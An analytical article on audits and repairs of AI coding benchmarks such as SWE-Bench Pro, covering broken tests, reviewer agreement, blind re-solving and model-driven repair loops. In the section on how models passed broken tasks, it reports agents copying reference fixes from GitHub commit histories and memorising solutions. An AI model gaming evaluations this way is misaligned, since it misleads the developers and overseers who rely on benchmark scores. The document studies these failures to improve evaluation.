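`[space][space]| Chapter 1 | 1`

A function that follows the description produces the first line, which the checker rejects, so the task counts as failed even if the rest of the model's work is correct. A cross-run would not reveal the problem, because the reference patch produces the two spaces that the test requires. A person comparing the texts by eye might also miss it, since web pages normally display two consecutive spaces as one.

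The extra space may come from an empty field. If the code writes a space, an optional chapter label, another space and the vertical bar, an entry without a label will start with two spaces. A model that wrote this code would pass if it never compared its output with the description, but would fail if it did and removed the extra space.

### Agents and engineers on the same tasks

The engineers called 49 more tasks broken than the agent review did, and they more often gave a task several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agent review found the same broad kinds of problem but undercounted them.

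The engineers' labels overlapped with the categories that the agent review had assigned in 74% of cases. This is not the rate at which the two reviews agreed that a task was broken. OpenAI doesn't explain whether one shared label was enough to count as an overlap. If it was, overlaps were more likely because the engineers often gave several labels.

The published totals give a rough estimate of how often the agent review and the engineers agreed. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. "Flagged" probably means the 200 tasks that the agent review called broken, since the engineers called only 249 of all 286 tasks broken. If so, both reviews called 200 tasks broken and 37 sound, and only the engineers called the other 49 broken. They agreed on 237 of 286 tasks, or 83%. Because both reviews called most tasks broken, they would agree on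 65% by chance, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.51.

Some of the disagreement could come from the evidence each side used. The agents explored the repository, which often resolves ambiguities in the description. For example, if every similar function in a project returns a list, the description hardly needs to say that a new one should too. Engineers who began with the description, the tests and the reference patch may have judged such omissions more harshly.

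This explanation doesn't work for low-coverage tests, where the gap was largest, because reading more of the repository can't make up for a missing test. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. A more likely explanation is that failed attempts draw attention to tests that are too strict, while a missing test causes no failure to investigate. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to check the tests against the requested feature.

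### How models passed broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The model that scored 80.3% failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks flagged as broken in the agent review, or 105 of the 249 flagged by the engineers. The real numbers are probably higher. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 109 of the 200, or 153 of the 249.

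Tasks that always fail (the share *u* in the simple model of scores) can therefore make up at most 19.7% of the benchmark. Most "broken" tasks can still be passed, and there are several ways to do it.

Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, so they could explain some of the model's passes on broken tasks, but not all. Even if the model passed every task whose main problem was low coverage, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers' count.

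A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing. It might choose the function name used in the tests by following the pattern of the project's other function names, or it might produce the required two spaces by accident.

Some models may have memorized the answers to benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, need a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

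Some agents looked up the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Dan and colleagues, who later repaired the benchmark, found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of these tasks.

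Finally, the reviewers may have been wrong about some tasks. A model that passes a supposedly broken task may have solved it legitimately, using clues in the repository that the reviewers missed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Agentpedia. It therefore failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found seriously faulty. Memory could explain many of these passes, but the score alone can't separate memory from good inference or from mistakes in the audit.

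### What the percentages can estimate

The audits' headline percentages have different denominators. In the table below, the last column counts unreviewed tasks as sound, except in the first row, where the random sample represents the whole benchmark.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | How OpenAI chose them | Faulty, among those reviewed | Faulty, in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 of 2,294 | At random | 68.3% | About 68% |
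| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed them | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agent review | 286 of 731 | An automatic filter flagged them | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | An automatic filter flagged them | 87.1% | 34.1% |

Only the 2024 figure comes from a random sample, and its strict rule for discarding tasks probably makes it too high. The 59.4% from February 2026 is the share of tasks with serious faults among those that o3 often failed, which OpenAI examined to find out why models were still failing, so it doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies of whether code patches are correct, and declined to combine their error rates because the studies had sampled different patches and tasks.

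The whole-benchmark figures for the 2026 audits are minimum estimates, provided the reviewers' verdicts are right. Neither of OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and OpenAI reports no separate review of a sample of them. The filter's precision was therefore measurable, at 70% by the agent review's verdicts and 87% by the engineers', but its recall was not. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the total would rise to 33–40% of the benchmark.

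The tasks left out of the two audits probably contain few tests that reject every correct solution, because o3 solved the unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified consistently. Weak tests are more likely to remain among them, because they help models pass and so keep tasks out of an audit based on failures. Yu and colleagues had an AI system write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed (about 20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The system strengthened the tests for half of the tasks, and for a similar share of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because additional tests can also reject valid alternatives, as Wu and colleagues point out. But the engineers flagged only 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for low coverage, and that figure is probably still far too low.

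*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits all 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym, a related training dataset, rather than starting from failures. Models wrote alternative fixes, ran the tests on them, and found 1,091 tasks (48%) whose tests rejected an alternative the models considered reasonable. Both model families used in the audit, Claude and GPT, confirmed 963 of these. The 48% rate can't be applied to OpenAI's benchmarks, where people had already screened the tasks or added missing requirements, but unlike the 59.4%, it describes a whole dataset.

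OpenAI responded to its July findings by calling for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It had published its reviewers' annotations with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it released no task-by-task labels for either 2026 audit, and argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Without these labels, other developers can't recalculate their scores on the sound tasks or examine the cases on which the agents and engineers disagreed.

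OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. This interest doesn't make the audit wrong, and anyone can confirm the mismatch in the Open Library task by counting the spaces. But competitors would need the labels to check the other 199 tasks counted in the agent review, or the other 248 the engineers counted.

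## SWE-Bench Pro V2: engineers rewrite instructions and others solve them blind

After its July 2026 audit, OpenAI advised against SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks. Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, instead repaired it with the AI developer Reflection AI. In October 2026 Dan and colleagues described the result, SWE-Bench Pro V2. The team discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks, edited 391 individually, and released the remaining 642.

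Engineers had already reviewed all of these tasks when Deng and colleagues built the benchmark, but a reviewer who knows what the tests check can easily miss that the description omits a requirement. For V2, the builders therefore had engineers who had not seen the solution attempt the tasks from the repaired descriptions.

### From 731 tasks to 642

The first repair round was small. It fixed 40 tasks whose reference patches contained test files or whose descriptions didn't follow the standard format.

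In the second round, an automated audit checked how difficult each task was, whether its description matched its tests, and whether it left room for cheating. The audit flagged 387 tasks, found 326 clean and crashed on the other 18. Engineers revised the flagged tasks in batches and reran the audit on each batch until about 700 tasks passed. They could not get the last 30 or so to pass through editing alone, but kept them for the time being.

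The third round used two new audits, which flagged 200 tasks. At least about 170 of these must have passed the second round's audit shortly before. The engineers had been editing tasks until that audit no longer flagged them, so passing it was weak evidence that a task was sound.

A final review then went through the whole set again and edited 340 more tasks, mostly in the files that control grading.

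### Comparing texts and studying failures

In the *artifact audit*, the first of the third round's two audits, a language-model agent compared each description with the list of graded tests and the reference patch. It ran no code. It looked for six patterns:

- the tests require something the description doesn't mention;
- the tests contradict the description;
- the description copies details from the tests or the solution;
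- the reference patch changes some behaviour that no graded test exercises;
- the tests read a data file that nothing creates;
- the list of graded tests names a whole file instead of individual tests.

The agent treated a very long list of requirements as a warning sign, because such lists were often transcribed from the reference patch. A human auditor reviewed the flags and marked the most urgent ones. The artifact audit flagged 161 tasks.

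For the *failure audit*, the builders first ran four agent configurations on every task: Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 in Codex, and both models in mini-swe-agent, a minimal program that gives a model little more than a command line. For each failed run, a language model read the record of the attempt, the patch, the checker's log and the tests, and decided whether the tested model or the task was at fault. It flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the description. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed.

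The failure audit can't find leaked solutions or weak tests, because these help a model pass. Comparing the texts can reveal both problems.

On the other hand, a task's description and test can look consistent until somebody writes a solution that their authors didn't have in mind. In the *vuls* task, the test expects "Sample" instead of "Sample.app". The original description said to keep the names of Mac applications exactly as the system returned them, apart from surrounding spaces. To notice the problem by reading, an auditor would have to work out that the program needs a substitute name if the system can't read the real one, that this name comes from the application's folder, and that no instruction says to drop the ending. An agent that writes the program has to choose some name, and if it chooses "Sample.app", the test rejects it.

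This method needs strong agents, because a weak one fails before it reaches the disputed detail. The two audits flagged only 15 of the same tasks, which suggests that both missed other defects.

### What the engineers were allowed to change

Engineers then reviewed the flags under a single rule. The description must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but it must not reveal how the patch implements that behaviour.

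The rule can make a description longer or shorter. The repaired *vuls* description includes an instruction to use the folder's name without the .app extension. The original description of a task from *tutanota*, an encrypted email service, was too specific, because it called for changes to the error-handling code around one decryption call. The repaired version states only the required result, that an error from the encryption library must reach the rest of the program as the program's own type of error.

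When a description and a test contradicted each other, the engineers had to decide which was wrong. They rewrote the description only if the test was right, and they did not edit tests to fit a description. Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. In the Open Library task that OpenAI found, the description specifies one leading space, but the test requires two. An engineer who believes the project intended two spaces can correct the description, but one who believes the test is wrong has to discard the task. The reference patch can't show which is right, because it passes the test either way.

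The engineers kept the tests fixed, so they had to discard many tasks. They dropped a task if its tests depended on how the reference patch was written, because a description that mentioned this would give the solution away. They also dropped tasks with weak tests, since they wrote no new ones except for a single check added to a task from *teleport*, a tool for controlling access to servers.

The SWE-Gym audit in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* followed nearly the same rule. Its repairs add a block of missing requirements to the description and leave the tests unchanged in all but one task. By contrast, the repair loop behind *Longtail-SWE* (2026) edits tests.

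### How the engineers judged 200 flagged tasks

Scale AI contracted 23 engineers, who worked in programming languages they use professionally. Together they spent 404 hours, about two per flagged task. For each claim, an engineer recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line of the file that supported the verdict. Urgent flags received a second independent review and then a third from the project team.

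Of the 200 flagged tasks, 68 were edited and kept, 43 were kept unchanged and 89 were dropped. Engineers set aside 73 of the 89 because fixing them would have meant changing the tests, the test data, the checker or the execution environment. The builders removed the other 16 before release, even though engineers had repaired them.

The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, so the two audits' combined precision was about three-quarters. Claims that a description leaked the solution failed most often. The engineers rejected these claims on 26 of the 45 tasks and upheld them on only 22 others. They upheld more than 85% of the other claims.

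Leakage is hard to judge because a good description and a leaky one can contain the same words. If a test requires an exact error message, the description has to quote that message, which also appears in the reference patch. An agent that searches for overlapping text will flag the quote as leakage, even though the engineers' rule requires it.

### Blind re-solving, step by step

An engineer who has just repaired a description is badly placed to judge it, having seen the answer. The builders therefore checked repairs by blind re-solving:

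1. One engineer confirms the flag and edits the description. In the *vuls* task, this engineer adds the instruction to remove ".app".
2. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, receives the edited description.
3. The second engineer writes a solution from the text alone.
4. The hidden tests run on that solution.
5. The edit goes into the release only if the solution passes.

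If the second engineer had known that the test expects "Sample", they might have removed the ending without being told to, and the check would have missed a faulty description.

A single blind solution can still miss an ambiguous description. If 70% of competent engineers would read the description the way the tests require, one solver would pass 70% of the time, and the ambiguous text would be released. If three solvers all had to pass, it would be released only 34% of the time (0.7³).

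Blind re-solving also detects only one kind of error, the rejection of correct solutions. If the description leaks the solution or the tests are weak, the second engineer passes more easily, so the check misses both problems. It also gives engineers a reason to put too much detail in the description. The ban on describing the implementation discourages this, but reviewers enforce it only by their own judgment.

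Dan and colleagues don't report how many edits failed at this stage. In the SWE-Gym audit, which used models instead of people, a repair counted as successful only if two models found no leak in the new text and the task then passed the whole audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 (31%) succeeded. If human repairs fail anywhere near that often, it matters a great deal which of V2's edits went through the blind check.

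### The 116 descriptions edited in the final review

According to the abstract of the V2 paper, a second engineer solved every revised task from the text alone. The detailed account supports this only for edits prompted by flags. It places the final review after the blind re-solving and mentions no blind check of the 116 descriptions edited in that review. Those are 69% of the 167 tasks in the release whose main repair was to the description. The other 51 were edited because of flags that engineers had upheld.

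The reported hours offer a weak clue. If the 404 hours cover all of the engineers' work, and judging the flags took one hour per task, 204 hours remain for blind solutions. Engineers edited 69 descriptions in response to flags, so each blind solution could have taken about three hours. If they also solved the 116 later tasks, the average falls to 66 minutes. That seems short for someone new to the task, since the reference patches change an average of 107 lines in four files, according to Deng and colleagues. But the 404 hours may cover only the judging of flags, in which case they don't show how long the blind solutions took.

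Most of the late edits were short and typically added an exact value, a piece of text, an ordering or a function signature that the tests already enforced. Each edit probably carries little risk, although an engineer who adds one missing requirement can still overlook a second.

The tested models partly substitute for the missing check, since they also work from the description without seeing the reference patch, and at least one frontier system solved each of the 642 tasks. However, Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the code and its fixes were public before these models were trained. A model that remembers a fix can pass even if the description has a gap.

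The doubt matters most for the Hard split, 51 difficult tasks within V2. The builders selected tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, which gave 54 candidates, and removed three after expert review. In the final review, reviewers edited 39 of the 51 descriptions. If models had failed a task because its description left out a requirement, the edit may have removed most of the difficulty, but the task stayed in the split.

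### Six kinds of defect

Dan and colleagues sort the 480 edited or discarded tasks into six categories and count each task once, under the defect its main edit addresses.

| Category | Repaired | Discarded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated test requirement | 119 | 22 | The *vuls* test expects "Sample", but the description never mentions removing ".app". |
| Contradiction between description and tests | 10 | 5 | In a *webclients* task, the description specifies one type of input (an Element) and the test supplies another (a Document). |
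| Solution leakage | 18 | 4 | The *tutanota* description points to the exact block of code to change. |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 | In *flipt*, the tests check a new cache only when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. |
| Checker or environment defect | 228 | 19 | A *teleport* test needs a program that isn't installed, and the checker counts the skipped test as a failure. |
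| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Two *ansible* tasks were dropped although engineers had rejected the claim of leakage. |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** | |

More than half of the 480 tasks had defects in the checker or environment. In 223 of the 228 repaired tasks, the repair changed only grading files. Many of these edits made the checker run fewer tests. In the benchmark's four projects written in Go, the old checker ran the entire project's tests, so a correct patch could fail because the machine ran out of memory or time. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file, so a correct solution would have failed if any unrelated test in that file failed.

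Some faults were in code that many tasks shared, and the builders fixed these everywhere. One was in how the checker installs the hidden tests, which come as a list of changes to particular lines of particular files. A *flipt* task asks for a new configuration format, and any good solution also updates a sample configuration file, which the hidden tests change too. If an agent had already edited that file, the old checker could not install the tests and failed the patch. A total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 failed for this reason. The new checker first restores every file that the hidden tests need to change, and no run has failed this way since.

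The tasks with unstated requirements give a rough idea of how much the two audits missed. Upheld audit flags led to 25 repairs and 22 discards, or one-third of the 141 tasks in this category. The final review led to the other 94 repairs. Some of these may have concerned details that most models would have guessed anyway, but the final review clearly did more than make minor improvements.

### What the two control runs can confirm

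On the finished set, every reference patch passed and every empty patch failed.

The first run can expose a broken checker or environment. One task failed its own reference patch because a data file had the wrong line endings, and the builders corrected it. The second run shows that the tests at least fail when there is no solution.

Neither run uses the description, so the two runs can't confirm the 119 repairs of unstated requirements. The *vuls* task would have given the right result in both runs even before its repair.

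They reveal almost as little about weak tests. In the *flipt* cache task, the reference patch passes, and an empty patch should fail because the cache functions don't exist yet. But a patch that adds two functions that do nothing useful also passes. Such a stub would be a much better negative control than an empty patch, and a coding agent could write one for every task at little cost.

V2 also moved grading to a fresh environment. The checker now receives only the submitted patch, so an agent gets no credit for changes it made elsewhere.

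### Scores after the repair

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four. The table shows some of the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested, each with a limit of 50 minutes per task.

| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
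| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

At least one system has solved each task in V2, so no task fails every solution, and *u* is zero in the simple model of scores. The results don't limit *w*, the share of tasks that always pass, or the number of tasks that accept certain wrong solutions. We would expect high scores from a benchmark with fair tests, but weak tests would also produce them.

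The attempts used in the failure audit also came from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The builders looked for tasks that had been unfair to these two models but did not do the same for Gemini or Kimi, which could favour the audited models. The advantage can't be very large, because the audit contributed only 39 new tasks and Kimi K3 still finished ahead of both versions of GPT-5.6 that the builders tested.

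The Hard split separates some systems that look similar on the full set. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 642 tasks, but almost 30 points behind on the hard ones. But there are only 51 hard tasks, so each is worth about two points, and GPT-6 Astra's 46 successes have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Dan and colleagues accept that the split can't rank the top four systems.

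To show the effect of better descriptions, the builders report results for 27 tasks whose descriptions they repaired. Every configuration tested on the original benchmark had failed 18 of these tasks, and all frontier systems now solve 15 of the 27. For example, no earlier configuration had solved the *vuls* task, but all five systems did once the description mentioned the .app ending. It's unclear how the builders chose these 27 from the 167 edited descriptions, or whether the 15 tasks all belong to the 18. The result is still hard to explain unless the old descriptions had real defects, because strong models rarely all fail a task that they can all solve after a sentence or two of clarification.

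### SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Another team, Zheng, Shang and colleagues, repaired the same benchmark at about the same time and published *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, who compare it with their own work, it refines 102 tasks drawn from public reports of problems and outside audits, including OpenAI's.

Starting from reports takes much less work than reviewing 731 tasks, but it probably produces a biased selection. People have a reason to complain when their model fails unfairly, but may never notice when it passes a weak test. The V2 builders checked every task for both kinds of defect.

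*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* checks its repairs by running models on the refined tasks, while V2 had engineers solve its tasks blind. Models can attempt a task many times, which can show that a description leads to the right behaviour in, say, only six runs out of ten. A single engineer can't show this. But a model may have memorised the original fix, in which case its success reveals little about the description. The best check would probably combine repeated model runs, to find unstable descriptions, with an engineer's blind attempt, to rule out memorisation as the reason for success.

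*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* also blocks access to websites that host code. After this change, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 points. Unfair tasks lower scores and access to solutions raises them, so a benchmark with both problems can produce a plausible score because the errors offset each other.

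### Why the same tasks yield 27%, 34% and 66%

The audits of these 731 tasks have produced four totals, and two of them happen to be identical.

| Share of the 731 tasks | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 200 | Tasks judged broken in OpenAI's agent review |
| 27% | 200 | Tasks flagged by V2's artifact and failure audits, before engineers checked them |
| 34% | 249 | Tasks judged broken by OpenAI's engineers |
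| 66% | 480 | Tasks that V2's builders edited individually or discarded |

The 66% is so much higher mainly because it counts repaired tasks rather than broken ones. The best model on the original benchmark failed only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 336 of the 480 repaired tasks before the repairs. Many of V2's edits removed a risk that affected only some solutions or some runs, such as a checker that occasionally ran out of memory. V2 also rewrote fifteen descriptions that had no defect.

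OpenAI's categories cover only descriptions and tests. If we leave out V2's checker and environment defects (247 tasks) and its miscellaneous edits (21), 212 tasks remain, or 29%, which is between OpenAI's two figures. This similarity overstates how much the results agree, because the two teams used different criteria. OpenAI did not count a missing requirement if a model could reasonably infer it, while V2's engineers added any requirement the tests enforced. V2 also counts leaked solutions, for which OpenAI had no category. OpenAI reviewed only the 286 tasks its filter had flagged, whereas V2's final review covered the whole set.

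OpenAI's 200 tasks and V2's 200 tasks are different sets. A researcher had made the final judgment on OpenAI's, while V2's were unconfirmed flags, about a quarter of which were wrong. V2's audits also came after two rounds of repair, so they may not have flagged tasks that were broken in the original. Two random sets of 200 drawn from the 731 tasks would share about 55. The real overlap is probably larger, but as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can count it.

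## Longtail-SWE: models solve, judge and repair tasks in a loop

The builders of SWE-Bench Pro V2 could discard 89 flawed tasks and still release 642, but far fewer tasks are available in less popular programming languages. In November 2026, three researchers at the company Nebius published *Longtail-SWE*, a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 languages that other coding benchmarks mostly neglect, including Clojure, Erlang, Kotlin and Swift. They tried to repair flawed tasks instead of discarding them, and used language models for most of the work. One model attempts a task, another judges whether the task is fair, and a third repairs it.

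### Too few tasks to throw away

Discarding flawed tasks makes a benchmark smaller and can also make it easier. For *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a 2025 benchmark of 300 tasks in nine popular programming languages, Kabir Khandpur rejected issues with unclear descriptions or with tests that would fail valid solutions. Khandpur acknowledges that this favours small changes, since a short fix is easier to describe completely and test fairly. The average reference patch adds 29 lines of code in that benchmark and 415 in Longtail-SWE. Repair explains only part of the difference, because Longtail-SWE also prioritised larger changes when there were too many to process.

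Longtail-SWE builds on an earlier method from the same company that filters tasks but does not repair them. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 tasks in 20 languages without any human review of individual tasks. They kept a task only if three models all rated its description clear enough. They chose a cautious prompt for these models. In a trial on the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had labelled in 2024, 83% of the descriptions flagged with this prompt were correctly flagged, but it caught only about 10% of the unclear descriptions.

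A model also gives each task a label. A means that the description is clear and the tests match it, while B1 to B7 stand for particular problems. When the Longtail-SWE builders compared the two methods, they counted only tasks with label A as usable under the old one. For their own benchmark they also kept tasks with two of the problem labels:

- **B2**: the tests need names, signatures or values that the description doesn't mention;
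- **B5**: the tests may depend on incidental details of the reference patch.

Longtail-SWE considered both problems repairable and dropped tasks with the other labels, such as those that depend on a web page the model can't open. Of the 3,261 candidates, 1,408 were labeled B2 and 1,096 were labeled A.

### From 3,261 candidates to 202 tasks

| Stage | Passing the old filters | Longtail-SWE |
|---|---|---|
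| Candidates | 3,261 | 3,261 |
| Kept after labelling | 1,096 | 2,640 |
| Tests behave correctly before and after the reference patch | 377 | 1,247 |
| Tests still do so in the final packaged environment | 364 | 1,201 |
| Accepted after repair | 197 | 533 |
| Hard enough for the benchmark | 80 | 237 |
| Left after a final audit | 68 | 202 |

The old method has no repair stage, so it would have released the 364 tasks as they were. The lower figures in the old method's column count the Longtail-SWE tasks that would also have passed the old filters. Under that method, 68 of the 202 final tasks would have been available. The builders stopped working on a language once it had at least 30 accepted tasks, so the fall from 1,201 to 533 isn't a failure rate.

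Some languages would have almost disappeared under the old method, which left two tasks in Scala, six in Kotlin and nine in Swift at the third stage. The new method left 78, 86 and 54. One reason is that in a compiled language, a test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet can stop the whole test program from building. No individual test then runs on the old code, so the cross-run can't record a failure that the reference patch turns into a pass. The builders had an agent based on the model Kimi K3 install each project and rewrite such tests where necessary. Among tasks with label A, this raised the number that passed the cross-run from 377 to 539.

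The 364 tasks from the old method also had many defects. GPT 5.6 Luna, one of the judge models, found at least one defect in 328 of them (90%). It flagged 300 for tests that require an undocumented interface or an exact output, and 323 for tests that cover too little. A later check by engineers showed that the judges reject too many sound tasks. But even if Luna had the same error rates as the full panel of judges in that check, about 87% of the tasks would still be defective.

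*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for repair. Its system generates questions about what robots and drones see. When the system checked and repaired drone questions throughout construction, 93.7% met all its requirements, compared with 10.4% when it only inspected finished questions. This measure favours repair, because the system keeps repairing a question until it meets those same requirements. But human annotators also rated questions made with checking and repair more highly, giving them an average quality score of 91 out of 100 across six sets of questions, compared with 68 for those made without it.

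### One repair round, step by step

Before the loop begins, the agent that installs the project also checks the description for hints about the solution. In one task, a user complains that a video library changes the logging of every app that includes it, and suggests three ways to fix this. The agent replaced the suggestions with "[HIDDEN]". It removed hints from 56 of the final 202 tasks.

Each repair round in *Longtail-SWE* then has five steps:

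1. A solver, which is a model working as a coding agent, attempts the task from the description. The checker runs the hidden tests on its patch.
2. A judge model examines the solver's work, the test results, the description, the tests and the reference patch. If the patch failed, the judge decides whether the solver or the task was at fault. If an incorrect patch passed, the tests are too weak.
3. If the judge finds a defect, a repair model edits the tests, adds an addendum to the description, or does both. It can't change the existing description or the reference patch, and the addendum must not reveal how the reference patch works.
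4. The builders' software runs the new tests on the old code and on the reference patch. At least one test must fail on the old code, and all the required tests must pass with the patch. If the edit doesn't meet these conditions, the previous version stays in place and the repair model receives the error logs.
5. The task goes back to the judge with updated results.

Once the first judge accepts a task, a second examines it, and then a third. The judges are GPT 5.6 Luna, GPT 5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and any of them can send the task back for repair. If the reference patch turns out to be wrong, the builders discard the task.

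The 237 tasks that were hard enough for the benchmark needed an average of 4.2 repair rounds, with a median of 4 and a range of 0 to 14. One judgment uses about 0.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and one repair about 3.3 million, so a typical task used roughly 17 million tokens, not counting the solvers' attempts. Using this many tokens per task makes more sense for Scala than for a Python benchmark with thousands of spare candidates, where it would be wasteful.

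Dan and colleagues had engineers revise task descriptions to match the graded tests. Longtail-SWE allows edits to both descriptions and tests, and two repairs show why changing the tests can help.

The first repair corrected a wrong rejection in *amoc*, a tool written in Erlang. Erlang programs can store text as a list of characters or in a compact form called a binary. The task is to make the program accept binaries as well as lists. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did this but failed because the tests also required the program to convert lists into binaries, which was not in the task description. The repaired tests only check that the program still handles lists successfully, and all three patches pass.

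The second corrected a wrong acceptance in *cardano-ledger*, the accounting code of a cryptocurrency. The task is to remove a certain kind of declaration throughout the code. One of Opus 5.5's patches left five of these declarations in, but the tests accepted it because they checked only a few places. The repaired tests check much more of the code, and the same patch now fails in exactly those five places.

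### When a stored solution can be graded again

After a repair that changes only the tests, the builders run the new tests on the existing patches. These patches are still fair examples of what the solver writes from the task description, because it never sees the hidden tests. Re-grading them needs only a test run, whereas a new attempt by GPT 5.6 Luna uses about 13 million tokens on average.

A repair to the description requires new attempts, because the solver might have written different code with the new text. In a task from *FlexiChains*, a statistics package, the model must write a function that merges two summaries of the same data. The original 68-word description didn't specify what to do if both summaries contain the same statistic. The tests required the later value to replace the earlier one, and the addendum now states this.

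An old patch that keeps the earlier value fails the tests only because its author had to guess, while one that keeps the later value passes, perhaps by luck. Neither result shows whether the addendum is clear, so a solver has to attempt the task again with the new text. These attempts serve much the same purpose as blind re-solving by engineers in SWE-Bench Pro V2, except that a model may remember the public fix.

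The builders repaired the descriptions first and kept them fixed while they repaired the tests. This order saves work because changing a description later would make all earlier attempts at the task out of date.

An addendum can also change what a task measures. The *FlexiChains* description grew from 68 words to 401, and it now includes several design decisions that a programmer would otherwise have to think about. Wu and colleagues argue that solving an original issue and solving an edited specification are different tests, so builders should report the source and date of any added requirements. Longtail-SWE's builders released both versions of every description, which lets others compare them.

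### The 35 tasks removed after three judges had accepted them

After the loop, the builders selected the harder tasks. A smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, attempted each accepted task three times. The builders moved tasks it solved all three times to a separate, easier set, unless that would leave a language with fewer than 15 tasks. Like the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2, this selection can keep a task that looks difficult only because it is unfair.

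The builders then tested eight model configurations on the 237 selected tasks, with three attempts each. They used the resulting 5,688 attempts for another audit, in which people worked with four newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They first corrected faults in the software that applies patches and reads test results. Then they looked for tests that rejected valid solutions or accepted invalid ones. They repaired the tasks they could and removed 35 that they couldn't fix without changing what the task was about. In some of the removed tasks, the tests didn't check a requested feature or conflicted with the reference patch.

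All three judges had accepted these 35 tasks, which are 15% of the 237. The share of accepted tasks with defects was probably higher, because the builders also repaired some of the others at this stage and don't report how many. One likely reason the judges accepted defective tasks is that the repair model edits a task until they stop objecting. This makes their acceptance weak evidence that a task is sound, as with the second-round audit of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

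As a last check, the builders had a model label the tasks again, and 196 of the final 202 received an A. This result isn't very informative, because the 364 tasks from the old method had also received an A, and Luna found defects in 90% of them.

Another concern is that models may do better on tasks they helped to repair, since the wording and tests could reflect their own interpretations. The results show no obvious sign of this. Kimi K3 installed the projects, repaired every task, was one of the judges and made some of the attempts, yet it came fifth of nine with 63.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no part in the loop but helped with the final audit, came first with 81.5%. The builders plan to study the effect directly.

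### Two engineers disagree about 65 tasks

To measure how well the judges work, the builders had two engineers review 65 tasks from different languages and stages of construction. The engineers worked separately and had to justify every verdict in writing. If they believed that the tests rejected a valid solution or accepted a wrong one, they had to give concrete evidence. One called 44 tasks defective and the other 41, and they gave the same verdict on 40 tasks. These figures determine the whole table:

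| | Second engineer: defective | Second engineer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First engineer: defective** | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| **First engineer: sound** | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| **Total** | 41 | 24 | 65 |

The observed rate of agreement is *p*ₒ = 40/65 = 0.615. To find the agreement expected by chance, we multiply the engineers' rates for each verdict and add the results:

*p*ₑ = (44/65 × 41/65) + (21/65 × 24/65) = 0.427 + 0.119 = 0.546.

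Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.615 − 0.546)/(1 − 0.546) = 0.069/0.454, or about 0.15, which is only slightly better than chance.

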